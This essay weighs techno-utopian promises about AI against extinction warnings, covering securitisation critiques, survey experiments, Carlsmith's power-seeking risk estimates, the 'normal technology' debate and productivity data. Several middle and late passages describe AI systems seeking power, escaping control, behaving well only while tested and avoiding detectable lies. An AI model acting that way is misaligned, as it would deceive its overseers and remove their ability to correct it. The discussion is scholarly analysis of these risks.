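Scholars of security worry more about who gains power from imagining a disaster than about whether the disaster is credible. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster argue in their book *Politics of catastrophe* that officials cannot act on an unknown future until they have imagined it in enough detail to make it seem real. They have studied exercises in which officials rehearse for a terrorist attack. According to DIIS's summary of their findings, *How do we prepare for the 'next terrorist attack'?*, these exercises often reduce the future to questions of space, such as who may enter a crowded place, how people leave it and where to watch them, so officials pay less attention to how attacks come about over time.

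Amoore adds that officials now treat uncertainty as a reason to act, where they might once have treated it as an obstacle. The Security Praxis blog post *Private consultancies, risky individuals and low-probability-high-consequences scenarios* takes up her example of e-Borders, a British border programme that the government contracted to Raytheon and a consortium including Serco, Accenture and Qinetiq. The post argues that when software from such companies scores how risky each traveller is, private technicians are in effect making decisions that belong to the state, and the calculation makes those decisions look impartial.

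One objection to acting on mere possibility is that it can give a small group exceptional powers without making them account for their use. When an event has no precedent, officials have to rely on someone's description of what might happen. Outsiders can't check that description the way they could check a historical record, so authority passes to whoever seems best able to imagine the event. If the imagined event is a disaster, urgency also gives officials a reason to skip the usual review.

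In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry extend this worry to human extinction. They discuss a proposal by Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, to treat humanity's survival as a security goal that could justify exceptional measures. They distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that might make harm possible later. A government can respond to a threat and then stop, but it has no obvious stopping point if it tries to secure humanity against every condition that might lead to extinction. Hobson and Corry fear that its security measures could become all-pervasive, and that a global security elite would run them within the existing international hierarchy.

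A ban on large training runs would raise both problems. Some authority would have to decide which runs were dangerous and inspect the computers. It would probably depend on advice from the few people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies it would be inspecting. But doing nothing would leave the decision with those companies. Anyone who fears concentrated power has to compare the authority with the companies, which already hold a good deal of power over AI.

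Like warnings, promises shift decisions to a few people. A minister can't inspect the medicine of 2035, so he or she relies on executives who claim to know where the technology is going. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed between themselves how much profit would count as AGI. Promises justify emergency powers less often, since people who miss a benefit are usually no worse off than before. But Andreessen presents AI's benefits as urgent by counting the people who die while they wait for them, and Vance and Trump do so by adding a race with hostile countries. The part of the objection about emergencies therefore applies only to some promises.

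In *Precaution against Terrorism*, Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener recommend that governments assess all the risks a counter-terrorism measure affects, including those it increases, before they adopt it. At the time, the United States had such a procedure for proposed health and environmental rules but not for security measures. The same approach would work for promises about AI. Reviewers of a plan to relax AI rules would ask what new risks people would face, and what benefits they would lose if the rules stayed in place. They would still need some estimate of how likely each future was, so they couldn't rely on mere possibility.

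### Coercion and permission

The best argument for treating promises more leniently is that acting on them doesn't force anyone to do anything. Someone who believes an extinction warning may want the state to ban research or monitor researchers, while someone who believes a promise may only want to be left alone to build something. People who doubt the promise can decline to invest or to use the product. Most people think a state needs a better reason to compel someone than to permit something. If so, a bare possibility might be enough to justify acting on a promise but not on a warning.

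Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) gives this argument its most striking example. Roughly, the hypothesis is that if people keep inventing, they will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation very likely, unless states become much better at policing individuals and at governing the world together. Hobson and Corry believe this leads to global surveillance and to policing that intervenes before anyone has done harm. Such a system would watch even people who had never touched a dangerous technology, and it would be hard to end because its operators could identify and stop anyone who organised against it.

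Private investment in AI is different. If Andreessen spends his own firm's money on a start-up that fails, the people who lose are mainly those who chose to take the risk. But people also use techno-utopian promises to argue that the state should deregulate and fund AI, and both policies do more than let people take their own risks.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that when the law leaves one person free to do something, another person has no legal right to stop them. If a legislature repealed a data-protection law such as the GDPR because of AI's promised benefits, companies would gain permission to use personal data, and the people the data describes would lose the power to refuse. They wouldn't face arrest, but they couldn't opt out by declining to use the product.

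Public resources raise a similar problem. Taxpayers who doubted the Strategic Computing Initiative could not withhold their share of its cost. If a government gives a data centre public land, nobody else can use that land. If it gives the data centre priority on a crowded electricity grid, other customers may have to wait for a connection or pay more. The government may even force landowners to sell land for a power line. Officials may have good reasons for these decisions, but they are using the state's power to compel.

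The measures still differ in degree. A person who loses a right over their data is much freer than a person under constant surveillance, and restoring a privacy law is easier than dismantling a worldwide police system. But it is misleading to compare the most extreme response to warnings with an ordinary response to promises. Many people who take extinction warnings seriously ask for safety tests or reporting duties, which constrain a few large companies. A test that delays one model by a month coerces fewer people than a repeal that takes a legal right from a whole population.

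The distinction between coercion and permission can therefore be used to defend people who act on a promise with their own resources, but not a government that acts on one. The strength of justification a policy needs depends on what it makes people do or give up, which varies as much among policies to speed up AI as among policies to slow it down.

### Speaking for humanity

People who warn of extinction and people who promise abundance both often speak on behalf of humanity. Hobson and Corry object that the word "humanity" suggests a unity that doesn't exist. In the past, people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilisation excluded others from it as "savages" and justified violence in its name. Even when the word includes everyone, it can hide the fact that some groups produce a danger and others are more exposed to it. Powerful states might then present their own interests as those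 of humanity.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related criticism from the perspective of the global South. It accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risks entirely, but disputes that they are the most important risks. It quotes an earlier argument that wealthy parties in the North try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example of actual suffering is the misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which began before today's language models.

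This objection is weak against the claim that everyone has an interest in preventing extinction. If AI killed everyone, nobody would gain, and a Kenyan farmer would have as much reason as a Californian engineer to prevent it. The objection is strong against proposals for prevention, because they would affect countries differently. A moratorium might destroy an industry in one country and deprive another, with few doctors, of a cheap way to diagnose disease. People who speak for humanity when they describe the danger still have to say who would bear the burden of avoiding it.

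The objection is stronger against promises, because extinction would affect everyone, whereas a benefit reaches people only if somebody distributes it. A drug can exist for decades while many patients can't afford it, and intelligence "too cheap to meter" could make the owners of data centres rich while putting other people out of work. Altman hoped for new policies to help people who lose their jobs, but he didn't say which countries would pay for them or whether they would reach workers in other countries.

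A promoter can answer by explaining how the benefits would spread. Cheap medicines do reach poor countries when governments or charities buy them, and a technique that costs almost nothing to copy may spread without much help. This would be a good answer if it included a plan. Vance needs this answer less than Altman does, because he promised prosperity to Americans and did not claim to speak for humanity. But speaking of "Americans" can also obscure differences between people who own shares in AI companies and people who compete with those companies' products for work.

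### Attention to present harms

Another common objection is that talk of distant futures draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bender and Hanna have made the same argument. It works only if attention is limited and people would otherwise spend the time they give to extinction on problems such as biased decisions or deepfake pornography, rather than on something unrelated to AI.

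*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If hype and investment increased at the same time as this talk, the talk may have caused the investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT did, and that the faster development then caused the fears. Even if the talk did attract investors, that would not by itself show that anyone neglected present harms. The paper accepts that companies might distract people if they spoke only about abstract future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

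Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how warnings affect the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Each person took part in only one experiment.

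In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later versions also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

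The warnings did make people take existential risks more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would support the charge that the warnings distract people from those harms. The p-value in brackets, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05.

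| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, five-point scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, ten-point scale | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, ten-point scale | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, ten-point scale | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only clear effect was that people who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of ordinary harm as well. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi found no drop when they repeated the measurement with a larger American sample. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

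These results count against the idea that people forget present harms when they hear about extinction, but they don't show how parliaments divide their time or how foundations divide their money. Participants answered just after reading a few headlines, and they could mark every harm as serious on a rating scale, whereas an official with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

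Promises have been tested less completely than warnings. One group read only about AI's benefits, so Hoes and Gilardi could compare its concern about harms with the control group's. They plot the ratings of all four groups, but their regressions estimate only the effect of the extinction headlines. Promises might well be more distracting than warnings. A frightening story about AI can make readers more suspicious of the technology in general, as it seems to have done in the first experiment, whereas a hopeful one might reassure them. Checking this guess would require analysing the benefit headlines in the same way.

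*WHO and artificial intelligence* reports that critics have described "strong" narratives about AI, which include both existential risk and the idea of AI as a powerful transformative force, as speculative and as a distraction from current harms. These criticisms apply to promises as much as to warnings, since time a minister spends on either radical abundance or extinction is time not spent on biased software. Schmidt reportedly even recommended neglecting climate change.

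### Speakers who profit

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that extinction warnings can be sincere and still serve as advertising. Companies that want trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that could kill everybody. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", although Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt.

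A profit motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't refute the claim, as an invented example shows. Suppose you think a promised cure has a 20% chance of arriving. A company with shares to sell would announce the cure 90% of the time if it was coming and 80% of the time if it wasn't, so its announcement should raise your estimate only to about 22%. If a laboratory with nothing to sell would also announce a real cure 90% of the time, but a false one only 10% of the time, its announcement should raise your estimate to about 69%. The company's announcement provides almost no evidence for the cure, but it would lower your estimate below 20% only if the company were more likely to announce a cure that wasn't coming than one that was.

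The millennium bug is a real case with a similar lesson. Furedi describes consultancies that predicted trillions of dollars in damage while they sold repairs. One industry commentator he quotes called their motive "all too obvious", but believed that many experienced people with no financial interest were also convinced. Alongside the predictions of famine and social collapse, there was a real fault in the way some software stored dates. Customers who ignored the consultants because of their fees would have been right not to expect a famine, but they would have missed the fault.

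People who apply this to extinction warnings need to show that the speaker profits. Serazio offers a plausible reason why warnings might help to sell AI, but he has better evidence that companies sell it with promises. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Warnings might work on investors even if companies leave them out of advertisements aimed at customers. But, as Big Technology pointed out, warnings also invite pauses that would hurt revenue.

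Promises are linked to profit more directly than warnings are. Altman's and Andreessen's companies both gain if people believe that AI will bring abundance. The objection therefore applies fully to promises, and it gives at least as much reason to check their claims as to check Coxon's. Promised cures are easier to test, because once a drug exists, a hospital with no stake in the company can run a trial of it. No one can test extinction this way, but independent researchers can test some of the claims the warnings depend on, such as whether a model disobeys instructions when given signs that no one is monitoring it.

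## What the promises and the warnings each assume

People who call a claim about AI speculative may mean five things: that it depends on a system nobody has built, that it depends on many uncertain events, that nothing similar has happened before, that nobody can test it in advance, or that it has no date. A claim can be speculative in one sense but not another, so it helps to check each separately.

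Amodei's cures and Yudkowsky's warning do equally badly on the first, since both depend on AI that does not yet exist. They differ more over past cases. Amodei can point to a long record of discoveries in biology, although nobody has ever made a century's worth of them in a decade. People who fear AI often point out that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

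Cures are easier to test than extinction, because researchers can study extinction only through the steps that might lead to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists narrower claims alongside Carlsmith's premises. One is that some AI systems will be aware of being AI systems and of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for signs of this awareness in today's models.

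Dates vary among speakers on both sides. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. Amodei's timetable has no fixed start date, and Yudkowsky's prediction has no date.

Counting the uncertain steps takes more work, because people who make these claims seldom list them.

### The two chains

The promise of cures and abundance rests on four main assumptions. AI must surpass human researchers, and people must keep it under control. Laboratories, clinical trials and public institutions must then work fast enough to turn its ideas into treatments and goods. Finally, the gains must reach people in general, not only those who own the technology.

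The extinction warning also makes four assumptions. AI must surpass humans, and people must lose control of it. Its aims must be incompatible with human survival. As Carlsmith explains, an AI system might harm people without hating them, simply because they were competing with it for resources or trying to stop it. Finally, people must fail to stop it in time.

The promises and the warnings start from almost the same assumption about what AI will be able to do. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and scientific research is among his examples. An AI system good enough to deliver Amodei's cures would meet that condition, even if it did not surpass generals or hackers. His argument also requires that the system make plans and understand how gaining power would affect them, which a tool that only answered biologists' questions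 might not do.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, shows how much the promises and the warnings share. As Lindsay describes its two endings, people either slow down and get an AI that is wonderful in almost every way, or they race ahead and AI wipes out nearly everyone. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* objects, much as Nordmann did, that both sides treat a possibility as a given. Politicians then plan around AGI instead of asking whether they want it.

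The chains separate at the second step, where people either keep control of the AI or lose it. The two chances must add up to 100%, so if people have an 80% chance of keeping control, they have a 20% chance of losing it. An argument that engineers will never make superhuman AI reliable enough to run a laboratory is therefore a reason both to doubt the promise and to take the warning more seriously.

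Some possibilities lie outside both chains. An AI system that people no longer controlled might treat them well, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent systems come to share good aims. Carlsmith doubts that they do, because a computer programmed to try to lose at chess won't start trying to win if it is made more intelligent. Conversely, an AI system might stay perfectly under control and help its owner design a plague.

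### An example with invented numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of surpassing humans and, if it does, people have an 80% chance of keeping control. If they keep control, institutions have a 50% chance of keeping pace, and if institutions keep pace, the gains have a 50% chance of reaching people in general. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the promise a 10% chance of coming true.

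For the warning, the first step again has a 50% chance, and losing control has a 20% chance. Suppose an AI system that nobody controls has a 50% chance of having aims incompatible with human survival, and people then have a 40% chance of failing to stop it. Under these assumptions, the warning has a 2% chance of coming true.

The remaining 88% is the chance that neither happens. It consists of a 50% chance that AI never surpasses humans, a 30% chance that people control a superhuman AI but its benefits are disappointing or badly shared, and an 8% chance that people lose control of it but survive.

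The table shows what happens to both totals when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Promise | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| AI's chance of surpassing humans falls from 50% to 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| The chance of keeping control falls from 80% to 50% | 6.25% | 5% |
| Institutions' chance of keeping pace falls from 50% to 10% | 2% | 2% |

Doubt that AGI will arrive lowers the probability of paradise and of apocalypse by the same proportion. Lindsay thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving soon, so he is consistent in dismissing both. It is inconsistent to dismiss the apocalypse, believing AGI is a fantasy, and then invest in the paradise.

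Doubt about control raises the likelihood of the warning proportionally more than it lowers the likelihood of the promise. In the table, it makes the promise three-eighths less likely but the warning two and a half times as likely. The imbalance is greater for people who feel nearly sure of control. If their confidence drops from 99% to 98%, the likelihood of the promise hardly changes, while that of the warning doubles. An investor may reasonably ignore a doubt that small, but a safety regulator should not.

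In this example, slow institutions only make the promise less likely to come true. In practice, they might also make the warning more likely to come true, since a government that takes ten years to approve a drug may also be slow to respond to a dangerous AI system.

### Does disaster need every step?

Salon's complaint about "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals" implies that an extinction warning depends on every one of its assumptions being true. People who fear AI often reply that there are many ways to lose control of it and only one has to happen. Carlsmith's report is a good test of both views because he listed his premises and assigned a probability to each.

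Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was concerned about AI systems that seek power. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with badly chosen goals might try to gain it and keep people from taking it back. His premises all concern the period up to 2070. In the table, "such systems" means the capable, planning systems described earlier, and each probability assumes the premises above it are true.

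| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
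| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so he asked readers not to put much weight on the figure.

Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe is also broader than extinction. He means an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future, and people could survive it as chimpanzees survive in a world run by humans. Turning his 5% into a chance of extinction would require an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is to kill everyone.

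Carlsmith warned that an argument with many steps can mislead. People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case each extra premise lowers the overall probability. If a cautious person gave each premise 80%, three premises would yield 51%, six 26% and ten 11%, even if the longer lists only split the same argument into smaller steps. Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six, so this was a weak check.

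Splitting a prediction into steps and multiplying their probabilities can also make a promise look unlikely. A critic could divide "AI cures cancer" into finding a target, designing a molecule, testing it on animals, running trials, winning approval, building factories and persuading insurers to pay. If the critic gave each of these seven steps an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 21%. That figure would be informative only if the probabilities rested on evidence, such as how often drugs fail in trials.

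Carlsmith also regarded his total as a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe, since it could happen even if some premises were false. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought his 5% estimate was much too low. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed with his conclusion but was concerned that the risk might be better understood as having many routes. A reader whose reply was summarised in the Alignment Newsletter expected that dividing the argument into six claims would typically make the total too low. The reader also doubted that AI would ever do trillions of dollars of damage and then stop short of catastrophe, because few systems would be able to do that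 much damage without also being able to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, Carlsmith's fifth premise should hardly lower the total. Setting its probability to 100% and keeping his other numbers raises the result from 5% to about 13%.

That is a substantial change, but it comes from an argument about one premise. Listing many routes to disaster isn't enough, because they may all depend on the same assumption. Ten ways of losing control of superhuman AI do not make superhuman AI any more likely to exist, and each still leads to disaster only if every attempt to stop it fails.

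The promise depends on people keeping control of AI, and this condition may have to hold at every company with a sufficiently powerful system. If ten companies each had a 97% chance of keeping control, independently of one another, the chance that all ten did would be about 74%. But the promise could be fulfilled in many ways, and partial success would still count for a lot. A specialised program that designs proteins might help to cure a disease without surpassing human researchers in general, and achieving half of Amodei's list would deliver most of what was promised.

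The utopian and the extinction outcomes each require more than one thing to go right or wrong, but either could still happen if some of the predicted steps were replaced by others. Each prediction therefore has to be judged on its weakest steps and on how many realistic alternatives there are to them.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* told Carlsmith that a 5% risk amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Whether 95% is too confident depends on how surprising the disaster would be. We reject most detailed stories about the future with more than 95% confidence. Carlsmith felt this doubt himself, writing that his scenario seemed like "a very specific way things could go", and Amodei's timetable is also very specific.

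### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first step of both chains as people usually describe it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argues that AI won't do much better than people who use AI, except at a few tasks, such as chess, where fast calculation is decisive. It predicts, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, which makes this part of the argument less speculative than most claims about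 superintelligence.

Their other main argument is that AI will take time to spread, because developers have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. The productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. It missed two-thirds of cases, partly because its developers had let it take into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

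In 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson thought this view fitted much of the evidence, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But many people who expect upheaval also expect it to begin gradually. *AI is not normal technology* makes this objection. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI must resemble earlier technologies.

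*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed answer. It argues that the most eager users set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy software, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, and the AI Futures Project expects this to lead to recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years.

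The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why AI's abilities should level off near the best human's. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers had to collect experience safely on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It thinks the cars took so long because AI needs far more data than a person does, and that engineers may be able to change that.

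Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that a better-designed AI would still face external obstacles. This is a good reply to people who promise cures, since even a well-designed drug must be tested in patients and approved. It is a less convincing reply to warnings of extinction, because an AI system that had escaped control wouldn't seek regulatory approval. It would still need computers, money and machinery, and Carlsmith thinks some of what it did to get them would be hard to hide. But we can infer little about how long it would take to steal computing power from how long regulators take to approve a medicine.

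Narayanan and Kapoor note that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they argue that nobody would give an AI system an important job until it had behaved well in lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly, for example, would never be allowed to run a factory. But a system might behave well only while people were testing it. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to also make it easier to detect. Someone who accepted their economics but not their confidence about control would expect cures to come slowly and still worry about disaster.

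The two sides also disagree about the word "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 it had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until astronomers measured its path more precisely. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that nuclear war also depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as the plans of particular leaders. It adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

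Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "speculative" also applies to promises. A lifespan of 150 years may be biologically impossible, which would make its true probability zero, and research might show this. Such a lifespan is therefore a speculative benefit by the standard they apply to misalignment.

### Comparing like with like

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both extremes, but many arguments about AI compare a modest claim on one side with an extreme claim on the other. A supporter of AI may say that it already helps doctors, while extinction is science fiction. A critic may say that AI already discriminates against job applicants, while radical abundance is a fantasy. Each compares a system that exists with one that doesn't. The modest claim is far better supported whether it describes a benefit or a harm, so the comparison shows only that small claims are easier to support than large ones.

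A fair comparison pairs promises with warnings of similar size. It would compare the benefit of a chatbot that catches a doctor's mistake with the harm of a sepsis tool that misses most cases, since both systems exist and a hospital can measure their effects. It might compare a large increase in the number of new medicines with failures of the size in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. It would compare the end of nearly all disease with extinction, because both depend on superhuman AI and on what happens to human control of it.

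Evidence about present AI systems can support an extreme claim only by supporting one of the steps in the argument for it. If an AI system finds a new drug today, that is some evidence that AI could surpass human researchers, but it is almost no evidence of whether people could control such a system or who would be able to afford the drug. This limit matters most when people argue about particular laws. A minister who wants to exempt the most powerful models from safety tests can't rely on the benefits of medical software that the tests wouldn't cover, and a campaigner who wants a worldwide moratorium can't rely on the harm done by biased hiring software that would keep running during the moratorium.

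## The evidence for the promised benefits

Nobody can yet test whether a superhuman AI would cure most diseases. But many people already work with weaker systems, and economists can measure how much of those systems' output becomes something other people use. These measurements offer evidence about whether institutions can keep pace with AI, which is one of the steps the promise depends on. The best data come from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do.

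### Code, releases and users

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which developers merge once they accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

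AI doesn't account for all of that increase. To isolate its share, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This comparison cancels out anything that affected everybody at once, such as pressure from management. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026.

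The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. One simple estimate of the average effect of starting was 42%. Two stricter methods gave estimates between 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They also consider the company close to an ideal case because it paid for AI tools without limits.

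The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that the developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes they had to undo did not rise either. However, they checked one another's work less. Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests before the mandate and 68% by the end, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a wider sample of 224 organisations with AI projects, where human reviewers came to write fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes with no traceable use of AI.

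In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at what happened to the code afterwards. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of how much each kind of output grew among developers who used every type of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

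| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who writes seventeen times as much code releases about 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues checked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, to see whether people used the new programs. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

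More activity does not necessarily mean more value, because the counts don't measure whether the work is useful. A programmer who writes three versions of a feature and discards two has tripled the code without giving customers anything extra. A repair counts as output even if AI introduced the fault, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the additional repairs fixed such faults. They concluded that developers had not gamed the target, but said their checks do not show how valuable the added code is.

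The counts can also miss benefits. Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that companies build for their own use, and such software never appears in an app store. In McKinsey's latest survey of businesses, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could now build it themselves.

### Profits and impressions

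For that survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant. McKinsey advises companies on how to adopt AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

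All of these figures are the respondents' own impressions, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. For example, He and colleagues mention early coding assistants that developers thought well of but that had modest or no measurable effects. The profit figure can also miss gains to customers. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition forces down prices, customers gain but profits may not change, so flat profits are better evidence against a promise to shareholders than against a promise to the public.

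Evidence of public benefit can be unreliable too. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a paper that claimed ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. The publisher later retracted it over doubts about the findings, after other works had cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Anyone who cited the paper as proof needs other evidence, though the retraction doesn't show that students learn nothing from ChatGPT.

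### Seven hundred mathematics papers

Mathematics provides better evidence than studies of office work about whether AI could outdo scientists, because it has problems that experts tried and failed to solve. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts.

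For about 42% of the main results, OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly free of logical gaps. Lean can't check whether the theorem is new or important, or whether the code matches the paper that mathematicians read. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a team that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different route from the paper.

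The results without Lean proofs are less certain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought their publication began a new era for mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the independent group advising OpenAI on the release stressed that its participation did not validate the results.

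Even if every manuscript were correct, we would know little about how reliable the model is. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. If all 372 were among these, the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes him telling Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems in a single attempt as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them. Some of the questions were so oddly specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them.

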